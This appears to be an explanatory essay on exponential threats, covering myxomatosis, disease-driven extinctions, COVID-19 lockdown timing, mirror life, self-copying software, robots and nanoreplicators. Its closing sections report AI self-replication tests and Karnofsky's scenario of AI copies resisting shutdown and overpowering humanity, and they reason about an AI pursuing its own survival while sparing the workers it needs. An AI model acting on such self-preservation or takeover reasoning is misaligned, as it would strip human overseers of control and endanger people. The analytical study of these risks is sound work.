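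The best-known test is myxomatosis, a disease caused by the myxoma virus. In its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, the virus causes only a harmless skin growth. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control European rabbits, which had not been exposed to it before, and the original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of those infected. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the virus spread across the rabbits' whole Australian range within five years. Within two years of the release, slightly milder strains that still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits had become dominant, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

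The rabbits also changed, as the few survivors passed on their resistance. According to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, this growing resistance then likely favoured deadlier viruses again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. Some of these strains killed faster than the original virus. Laboratory rabbits have not evolved resistance, so these results measure how dangerous the virus had become, and wild rabbits would probably have fared better.

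Myxomatosis therefore supports the trade-off theory but gives little reason to expect that a deadly human epidemic would become mild. The first milder strains were still extremely deadly, and the later ones did not stay mild. Rabbits breed quickly enough to evolve resistance within years, but a human generation lasts decades, so people would have to rely on whatever resistance they already had.

The trade-off also disappears if death comes late. A disease that killed nine in ten patients, but only after they had stopped being infectious, would spread just as well as if they had survived. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* cites a related warning from May and Anderson that a host and its pathogen end up in harmless coexistence only if transmission and the length of the infectious period don't depend on how harmful the pathogen is. Some natural pathogens therefore grow milder, but only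 under some conditions.

### When disease has driven animals extinct

Diseases have wiped out other species, although the simplest models predict that they can't. De Castro and Bolker (2005) explain in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* that a parasite with only one host species and density-dependent transmission should always die out before its host does. As the hosts become scarcer, an infected one eventually meets too few others to keep the infection going. Researchers most often attribute real disease-induced extinctions to a population that was already small or to a reservoir, meaning another species or a place where the disease could persist.

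McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, add frequency-dependent transmission, which is common in sexually transmitted and insect-borne diseases. Such a disease can keep spreading even when few hosts are left. Tasmanian devils, for example, may spread a contagious facial cancer mainly by biting one another when they mate, and they seek out mates even when few devils remain. But according to *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 article about this cancer, there was no known case of a pathogen confined to one host species driving that species entirely extinct.

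Islands have lost many species to disease. Black rats reached Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean in 1899, and within a decade both native rat species had apparently died out. Museum specimens of the native rats carry traces of a blood parasite common in black rats, but only if they date from after the black rats arrived. This is strong circumstantial evidence that disease wiped out the native rats, though nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to them. In Hawaii, at least twelve species of land birds disappeared around the time people first detected avian malaria there, and several surviving species live only at altitudes too cold for the disease to spread.

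In one count that McCallum and colleagues cite, only 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of animals and plants were attributed to infectious disease. They think this number is probably too low, because disease leaves little evidence once a species is gone and often acts together with other causes.

Chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease of amphibians, shows that the danger extends beyond islands. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues conclude in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019) that it contributed to declines in at least 501 species, about 6.5% of all known amphibians. Of these, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. Most of the evidence is retrospective, because the declines peaked in the 1980s and scientists discovered the fungus only in 1998. Habitat loss and other pressures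 also contributed to some species' declines, but other species died in large numbers in undisturbed places.

The fungus remains highly lethal, infects many species and spreads easily. It also survives in water and in animals that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting a species that has almost disappeared. A species that has declined severely has less than a one in ten chance of showing signs of recovery. But the fungus has not eliminated most of the species it harmed. Scheele and colleagues found smaller declines in species with large ranges, perhaps because part of a large range is likely to be too dry or otherwise unsuitable for the fungus.

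Humans have a huge population and live in almost every climate, so by this evidence they are much safer than a frog confined to one mountain range. After a catastrophe, a few thousand survivors in scattered groups would be more vulnerable, like an island species, and a disease that also lived in animals could infect people again after it had stopped spreading between them. McCallum and colleagues stress that a disease often only makes a species rare, and that something else then drives it extinct. For people, that could be hunger or a lack of clean water.

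### What can humanity infer from its own survival?

If humans had gone extinct, nobody would be alive to report it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that people who estimate catastrophic risks from their own past therefore tend to underestimate them. If this is right, the fact that no epidemic has killed everyone may show only that humanity was lucky.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much the objection matters. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would give them about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would give them about a one-in-ten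 chance, so that figure is a more tentative upper limit.

The team then corrected for the fact that a species must survive long enough to develop science before it can study its past. If science took a million years to develop on average, but extinction typically came after a thousand, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, after about a thousand years. They would look back on a much shorter history than humans do. In the simplest version of the model, the correction raises the limits on risk by less than a factor of two.

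This reply fails if science necessarily takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to ask the question would then have a long history, even if its past had been very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible, partly because some human communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before others. They also found their limits consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which humans could have observed whether those rates were high or low. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, entirely rejects the claim that unobservable catastrophes bias the historical record.

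The objection applies mainly to extinction. If an epidemic had killed half of humanity in the past few centuries, many people would have survived to record it. The lack of any such record is therefore evidence that natural epidemics on that scale are rare.

A more serious weakness is that the limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, and the world has changed. For most of those 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups with no fast way to carry a disease between continents. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have raised the extinction risk from natural disease at least 14-fold on their most cautious limit, or 870-fold on their most optimistic one, for it to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year. Modern travel and crowding might conceivably have raised it that much, and the long record of survival can't rule that out. The record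 also provides no limit on the risk from engineered organisms.

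## Why do warnings and responses come too late?

People can stop an exponential threat before it runs out of victims, but it is far easier while the threat is small. The response lag is the time from the start of a threat to the moment when countermeasures take effect. If the lag is L and the doubling time is T, the threat grows during the lag by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Response lag | Doubling every six days | Doubling every three days | Doubling every day |
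|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.2-fold | 5-fold | 128-fold |
| Two weeks | 5-fold | 25-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Four weeks | 25-fold | 650-fold | 270 million-fold |

Halving the doubling time does as much harm as doubling the lag. A government that can just keep up with a disease that doubles every six days would have to respond twice as fast to do equally well against one that doubles every three. The Slammer computer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, fast enough to grow more than a hundredfold during a one-minute lag. People can't respond that quickly, so defences against such a worm have to be in place already or work automatically.

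### Old news

Deaths are hard to miss, but they lag behind infections. If infections double every three days and people die three weeks after infection, the number of infections doubles seven times, or grows 128-fold, between a person's infection and death. If one infected person in a hundred dies, the first death implies about 100 infections three weeks earlier and nearly 13,000 by the day of that death.

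England's first COVID-19 death came on 5 March 2020. On 12 March the government asked people with a cough or fever to isolate. It advised everyone to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Testing could have revealed the spread sooner, but the UK had little capacity for it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025) concludes that decision-makers therefore failed to appreciate how far the virus had spread. It did not become clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as they had thought.

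Evidence of whether a countermeasure works arrives just as slowly. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated when the growth of confirmed cases in England changed. Cases grew by 21% a day, doubling every 3.6 days, until 20–23 March, although voluntary distancing had begun on 17 March. The first full day of lockdown was 24 March, but its effect appeared in the case counts only between 3 and 7 April. A government that waited to see the results of each measure before trying a stronger one could lose more than a week each time.

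### What a week cost in 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, said in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that the evidence suggested this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry also thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

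The figure comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They simulated transmission in care homes, hospitals and the wider community in seven regions, and fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies. They estimated 48,600 deaths with the lockdown as it happened, 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400) if it had started a week earlier, and 132,800 if it had started a week later. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have made less difference, preventing about 8,300 deaths by December, because infections were no longer growing exponentially when it ended.

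In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the Inquiry had presented this result. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* says the executive summary overstated the number's certainty by claiming that modelling had "established" it. The regulator had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the wording was too definitive but said the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

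The second criticism changes the number a lot. When Arnold and colleagues also moved both sets of measures a week earlier, their model gave 74% fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. A rough calculation with their growth rates gives only about 40% fewer cases if the lockdown alone had come a week earlier. Their 74% is almost exactly what the lag formula predicts, since cases growing by 21% a day increase 3.8-fold in a week. But this match is weak confirmation of the formula, because their model is little more than exponential growth at three successive rates.

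*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimates how transmission changed in each US county from mid-March, then simulates the same changes happening one or two weeks earlier. In the preprint, changes one week earlier would have prevented 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May, about 35,000, and changes two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%. In the New York area, where the virus was spreading fastest, changes one week earlier would have prevented 86% of deaths.

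They also simulated what would happen if the country relaxed its precautions in early May. Confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks before they surged, so the relaxation would have looked safe at first.

Models of other countries give similar results. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, describes a model of China's epidemic that reached about 352,000 cases if measures came five days later and 41,000 if they came five days earlier. In a German model, a five-day shift changed the number of cases at least threefold. Both results match the lag formula for a doubling time of just over three days.

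The results of all these models depend on the assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well earlier. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, since people may be less willing to stay at home when few of them know anyone who is ill. A Johns Hopkins University review of the preprint adds that it lumps many different measures together and applies mainly to dense cities. The cut-off dates also exaggerate the benefit of acting early, because people who escape infection in spring can still catch the disease in autumn. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.

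Some statisticians dispute that the lockdown turned the first wave around. From the dates of deaths, they calculate that infections in England were already falling before 23 March. Knock and colleagues' model allows the trend in transmission to change only on the dates of major policy changes, and when the critics relaxed that restriction, infections peaked before the lockdown. If they are right, the lockdown contributed less to the turnaround and voluntary measures contributed more. Even so, whatever stopped the growth would have saved more lives a week earlier. The models are therefore much better evidence for acting early than for any particular measure.

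### Guessing in straight lines

One possible reason for delay is exponential growth bias, the tendency to expect growth to continue in a straight line. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments on this bias, conducted with paid American participants in March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days.

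The first experiment asked people to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46%. In the second, a short warning about this mistake made the guesses more accurate. In the third, everyone was told the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number fifteen days later. Participants who estimated in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. In the second and third experiments, people given the warning or the three-day steps also supported social distancing more.

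In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third experiment with 128 German university students in November 2020. The students had recently studied mathematics and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months, so the bias should have been weak. But those who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher than the others. They were also more supportive of limits on social contact, though not measurably more supportive of masks or closing restaurants. The study also found signs that 10–15% of the original American participants had answered carelessly, which would have inflated the estimates. Schonger and Sele (2021) found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it.

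The bias therefore seems real and common, but its effect on policy is less certain. The German students learned that US cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days. At that rate, cases would have reached 1.6 million after another fifteen days, but growth slowed and the actual count was about 460,000. A student who guessed well below 1.6 million had misunderstood the mathematics but might still have made the better forecast. The experiments also tested members of the public, whereas governments had professional modellers to do the calculation.

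### Reasons to wait

The modellers' main problem in early 2020 was poor data. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, a BBC report on the Inquiry's findings, explains that containment had already failed by 12 March, but scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. England's chief medical officer also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment.

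*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn before someone has to decide how to respond. A government that waits until it is sure lets the disease grow in the meantime. Waiting for better information is often sensible, and it can lead to a better choice if a disease spreads slowly enough.

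Early action is also hard to defend in public. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, imagine a drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5% full, and a minute later it overflows. Anyone calling for drastic measures at five minutes would be pointing at a nearly empty pool. If the measures worked, the pool would stay nearly empty and the measures would look excessive. Some early alarms are false, and a government that closed its borders at every alarm would soon lose public support.

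Delays continued in autumn 2020, even though the UK by then had far more testing and the experience of a first wave. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" began only on 23 October. According to the Inquiry, a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, which the Inquiry credits with slowing the growth in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown.

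### Earlier warning

Infected people shed many kinds of virus into sewage, even if they feel well or never take a test. In New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020, the amount of coronavirus in sewage sludge rose one to four days before hospital admissions did. If cases double every three days, a warning four days earlier is useful but only modestly so, allowing a government to act when the epidemic is about 40% as large as it would otherwise be.

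The gain could be much larger for a disease that nobody is looking for. An ordinary laboratory test detects only the pathogen it was designed for, whereas sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can in principle reveal an unknown one. This is harder with sewage, because most of the material comes from harmless microbes and a new virus may be too rare to notice until many people have it. Samples from travellers can reveal a disease as it arrives from abroad. A United States programme sequences nasal swabs from volunteers at airports and tests wastewater from aircraft.

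Sequencing can identify a new variant quickly and still leave little time to respond. Scientists in South Africa reported Omicron on 24 November 2021, only 15 days after the earliest known infection. By then, travellers had already taken the variant abroad, and infections would have grown almost tenfold at the doubling time of 4.6 days measured in South Africa. The warning gave other countries a few weeks to offer booster vaccinations and prepare hospitals, but it came too late to contain the variant.

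Participants in ten pandemic exercises also ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). The research organisation RAND ran the exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and other experts, using a scenario that began with the accidental release of a virus made with the help of AI. The ranking is the judgement of experienced people in an imagined crisis, not an estimate of how many days such a system would save. A faster alarm would not have helped much in Wales in October 2020, when the government already had the advice and took 18 days to act on it.

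### Vaccines in 100 days

China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 65 days later, on 16 March. On 2 December, 326 days after publication, the UK became the first country to approve a vaccine that had completed a large trial. Most of that time therefore went on testing and preparing for manufacture. Earlier work on related coronaviruses also gave researchers a head start that they might not have with another kind of pathogen.

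In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines ready for approval and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat, more than three times as fast as in 2020. But if cases of an unchecked disease doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough to go from one person to all of humanity. Even a vaccine that met the target would arrive too late unless other measures slowed the spread.

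A fast vaccine is much more valuable if people slow the disease in the meantime. If precautions stretched the doubling time to a month, infections would grow about tenfold in 100 days but almost 1,900-fold in 326. Vaccinating people after approval takes more time. A year after the UK's approval, more than 40% of the world's people had not had a first dose, and in low-income countries the share was over 90%. Vital workers can use masks and other protective equipment almost immediately if they already have them in storage.

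### Places that acted early

New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March 2020, when it had about 200 known cases and no deaths. The UK had locked down two days earlier, with more than 6,000 known cases and over 300 deaths. Measured in doublings, New Zealand acted much earlier in its outbreak. It had eliminated the virus by June and recorded about 25 deaths that year among five million people. At the death rate of England's first wave alone, which Knock and colleagues put at 86 per 100,000, it would have had more than 4,000 deaths.

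Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China's outbreak became widely known. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020 among more than 23 million people, without a national lockdown. Its officials had been preparing for such an outbreak since the SARS epidemic of 2003.

Both are islands that could control who arrived. So is Great Britain, but London is one of the world's busiest travel hubs, and infected people repeatedly brought the virus there. Vietnam has long land borders, including one with China, but it also acted early and recorded only 35 deaths in 2020. In 2021, however, the more contagious Delta variant arrived when few Vietnamese people had been able to get a vaccine, and more than 30,000 died. New Zealand kept its borders closed until most of its people were vaccinated, and its early success lasted.

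Acting early was not enough in Peru. The country announced a national lockdown on 15 March 2020, when it had 71 confirmed cases and no deaths, but it went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world. Hospitals ran short of oxygen and intensive-care beds. Most workers had informal jobs with no sick pay, and many homes had no refrigerator, so people kept going out to earn money and to buy food in crowded markets.

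## Could engineered organisms, software or machines spread further than natural diseases?

Natural epidemics have stopped short of killing everyone because they ran out of susceptible people, were slowed by precautions, failed to reach remote places or left some of the infected alive. Some biologists fear that an engineered organism could weaken all of these limits at once. Software and machines avoid these limits because they multiply without infecting anyone, but they need hardware, electricity and, for now, many human workers.

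### Engineered organisms

Pathogens often evolve a compromise between traits, as myxomatosis did in its deadliness, but scientists engineering a pathogen need not accept the same compromise. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous research by its likely results, such as an organism that spreads more easily or resists immunity, vaccines or treatment. Such an organism could infect a larger share of people before it ran out of hosts, and only stronger precautions would stop it. The final-size equation would still apply if the organism spread only from person to person and survivors became immune.

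Mirror life might not follow that equation. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property called chirality. Living things build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would be a cell made entirely of the opposite forms. None is known to exist. Ordinary life could be turned into mirror life only in a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and the change would require reversing every chiral molecule at once.

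In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists advised against creating mirror cells, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural cells. Some of the scientists had hoped to create such cells themselves, and most had started out sceptical of the danger. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to mirror-image ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also not attack mirror bacteria. The group could not rule out pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

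If they are right, each of the natural limits would fail for a different reason. Survivors who gained little immunity would stay susceptible, so the pool of hosts would not shrink as it does in the SIR model. Bacteria living in soil, water and wildlife could infect people who avoided one another, and could eventually reach remote places. A microbe that thrives outside its hosts also loses little when a host dies, so natural selection would do little to make it milder. The chytrid fungus that devastated amphibians has some of the same advantages. Mirror bacteria might also infect crops, and hunger could then kill people who had escaped infection.

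Mirror bacteria would not necessarily spread quickly. Adamala and colleagues give no doubling time, and an organism that moved through soil and wildlife might take years or decades to cover the world. Their main concern is that the harm would be broad and irreversible. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

### Doubts about mirror life

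Critics of the warning dispute whether mirror bacteria could survive in the wild, whether they would cause disease, and whether anyone could build them.

In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would find less food because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but think freedom from predators could make up for it. Models can't settle the question yet because there are no mirror cells in which to measure growth and death rates.

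The mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it less able to cause disease. The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a meeting of twelve experts, describes the balance between these effects as unknown, and adds that even modest growth inside the body could do harm by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror-form amino acids and that animals can make antibodies against them. The immune system would therefore have some defence, although they expect an important part of its response to fail. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist unnoticed, since most of the microbial world is unexplored. There is no evidence of such microbes, but if they exist, the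 rest of life copes with them. Imperiale and Casadevall still conclude that the risks far outweigh the benefits.

Estimates of how soon anyone could build a mirror organism vary widely. Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away, and two members of the group, writing in Think Global Health, estimate 10 to 30 years. Participants in the British meeting reached some consensus on "at least decades" but said a breakthrough could shorten this. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers the goal far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, and a living cell has hundreds to thousands of different components. He thinks a ban on basic research is premature and proposes waiting until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to build,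 he thinks governments would still have time to act.

That milestone may be closer than it looked in 2025. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a synthetic cell nicknamed SpudCell, which University of Minnesota researchers reported in 2026. They assembled it from non-living chemicals, and it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, nor is it fully alive. But if AI speeds up laboratory science as much as it has sped up mathematics, forecasts based on the past pace of human research could be much too long.

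### Rules made in advance

Public bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) judged that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published on 9 March, calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and asks for a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because the knowledge needed to make more mirror organisms could spread quickly once one existed.

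This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the statements rely on the same 2024 analysis. WHO cites it throughout, and two of its authors were among the twelve experts at the British meeting. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records more disagreement at an American workshop in September 2025. Participants differed on whether mirror cells would threaten natural environments, and one noted that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing. The fund that requested the workshop has an advisory committee made up of eleven authors of the 2024 analysis, which makes the range of views recorded there more significant.

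The strongest rule so far is a US policy that, since 20 July 2026, has classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that the federal government may not fund. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules. The policy exempts most purely computational research and does not stop privately funded work; doing so would need further legislation. No binding global ban exists. Scientists disagree about how early in the research a ban should apply, because some of the same techniques produce useful drugs. The Straits Times article favours closer scrutiny as research approaches a self-replicating organism, rather than a single cutoff.

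Imperiale and Casadevall argue that even a remote chance of mirror bacteria escaping matters if an escape could threaten humanity's existence. They add that the main practical benefit, making mirror molecules in bulk, may be available by safer means. This is a good argument against building mirror bacteria even if the sceptics are probably right, but it doesn't show that the bacteria would kill most people.

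### Software that copies itself

No organism multiplies as fast as the Slammer worm did. But software can kill large numbers of people only by disabling or misusing physical systems, such as hospitals, power grids or weapons.

A worm also runs out of vulnerable machines, because it carries a fixed set of methods and can't spread further once owners repair the flaws it uses. An AI system that could find new flaws as it spread would have a larger and changing supply of targets. But a leading AI model is far larger than a worm and needs specialised chips to run well. Sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, about 900 times Slammer's doubling time. Far fewer than 8.3 billion computers could run such a model, so the spread would end long before the 33rd doubling.

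Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether two openly available AI models could copy themselves when told to (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). One produced a separate working copy of itself in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. This showed that copying itself is not very hard for a model that already has access to its own files and a suitable computer, but a system spreading against its owners' wishes would have to obtain both.

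*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested those other steps separately, in 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models were weakest at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. By December 2025 the institute had reported that two leading models passed more than 60% of its self-replication tests. The institute had seen no model try to copy itself without being asked, and thought such an attempt unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

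Those tests are at least a year old and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they probably understate what current models can do. They also took place in simplified settings where nobody was trying to find and delete the copies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that since the report came out early that year, AI agents have acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

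So far, the larger measured harm comes from people using AI to attack computers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Neither warning describes AI spreading by itself. The danger to life comes from attacks on infrastructure, because a single successful one could endanger more people than a million infected laptops.

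### Robots that build robots

Machines multiply far more slowly than programs, because every copy needs metal, chips and energy. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect AI first to direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Robot-run factories using roughly today's physical technology could double about once a year, and faster as the technology improved. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

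A simple formula shows what a yearly doubling would require. If machines produce new machines equal to a share g of their own number each year, and a share w wears out, then

doubling time = ln 2 / (g − w)

With g at 80% and w at 10%, the stock doubles in about a year. Existing industry grows far more slowly, partly because it needs human workers, whose numbers grow slowly, and partly because most of its output goes to consumers. Robot-run industry could put nearly all of its output into growth. But if the average robot lasted only a year, w would be 100%, and the same factories could not replace robots as fast as they wore out. The calculation must also include everything the robots depend on. A robot factory that doubled every year would soon stall if mines, chip plants and power stations took ten years to double.

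Suppose one million robots existed, along with an industry that could copy both the robots and itself. The robots would need about 13 doublings to reach 8.3 billion, one for every person alive. That would take about 13 years if their number doubled every year, or 13 months if it doubled every month. Halfway through that time, there would still be fewer than 100 million robots.

Energy would probably be scarcer than metal. At 70 kg each, 8.3 billion robots would weigh about 580 million tonnes, less than a third of the steel the world makes in a year. But if each used 500 watts around the clock, they would need over four terawatts of electricity, more than the world now generates. Robots could build power stations too, but the number of stations would have to double as fast as the number of robots.

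Even if robots doubled in number every month, they would multiply much more slowly than an epidemic that doubles every three days, and their factories would be much easier to see than a virus. People would therefore have longer to respond, but they might choose not to, since owners would profit from each doubling and governments might fear falling behind their rivals. If there were eventually a robot for every human, the danger would depend on who or what controlled the robots, and on whether they competed with people for land, power and materials.

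### Microscopic replicators

The fastest-spreading machines anyone has seriously proposed are replicators the size of bacteria. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that such devices might consume the living world, an outcome called "grey goo". A replicator weighing a trillionth of a gram would need about 100 doublings to equal the dry mass of all life on Earth, roughly a trillion tonnes. At one doubling an hour, that would take just over four days.

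Robert Freitas explained why it could not happen that fast in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). He assumed that breaking down and rebuilding living matter would use about 100 million joules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat. For a trillion tonnes, or 10^15 kg, the total is

10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 10^23 J

In the four-day case, the replicators would release half of this heat in the final hour, at more than a hundred times the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. Their own heat would destroy them long before they finished.

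Freitas calculated that replicators that warmed the planet by about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume everything. Spread over that time, 10^23 joules is about 3.7 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The total is about a hundred times the power humanity uses. Freitas concluded that faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to detect, which would give people time to deploy defences.

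His limit protects people less than it protects the biosphere. All living humans weigh about half a billion tonnes, less than a thousandth of the mass in the calculation, so replicators that affected only people or their crops would release far less heat. The calculation also assumes that someone is watching for the heat and has defences ready. The 20 months are therefore a minimum time for consuming all life within a given amount of warming, not an estimate of how long humanity would have.

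Nobody has yet built such a replicator, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that a machine could not assemble things atom by atom, because its manipulating "fingers" would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered in 2003 that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. Bacteria show that microscopic replicators are possible, but not that engineers could make ones that are faster, tougher or able to eat anything. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology would not need free-roaming replicators, so only someone who specifically wanted them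 would have reason to make them.

### Why AI still needs people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky imagined that a company had just trained the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. After four or five doublings, there would be as many copies as people. Karnofsky did not address whether the AIs would try to defeat humanity, but he concluded that they could do so without being cleverer than people if enough copies worked together.

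Karnofsky thought a large population of AIs would probably find ways to prevent people from switching off their computers, for instance with the help of human allies. But AI also depends on mines, chip plants, power stations and repair crews, and people still do much of the work in all of them. If most of those workers died, the machines would fail one after another with nobody to replace them. An AI system that pursued its own survival would therefore have a strong reason not to kill the people who maintained it.

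This dependence gives people only limited protection. It deters only a system that values its own future and understands what that future requires. A computer worm cannot foresee consequences, and a reckless AI system, or a person using one as a weapon, might misjudge them. Nor would an AI system need to keep everyone alive. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. That is less than 1% of humanity, although those people depend on farmers, doctors and many others. An AI system could in principle cause a global catastrophe, or take control of governments, while sparing the workers it needed.

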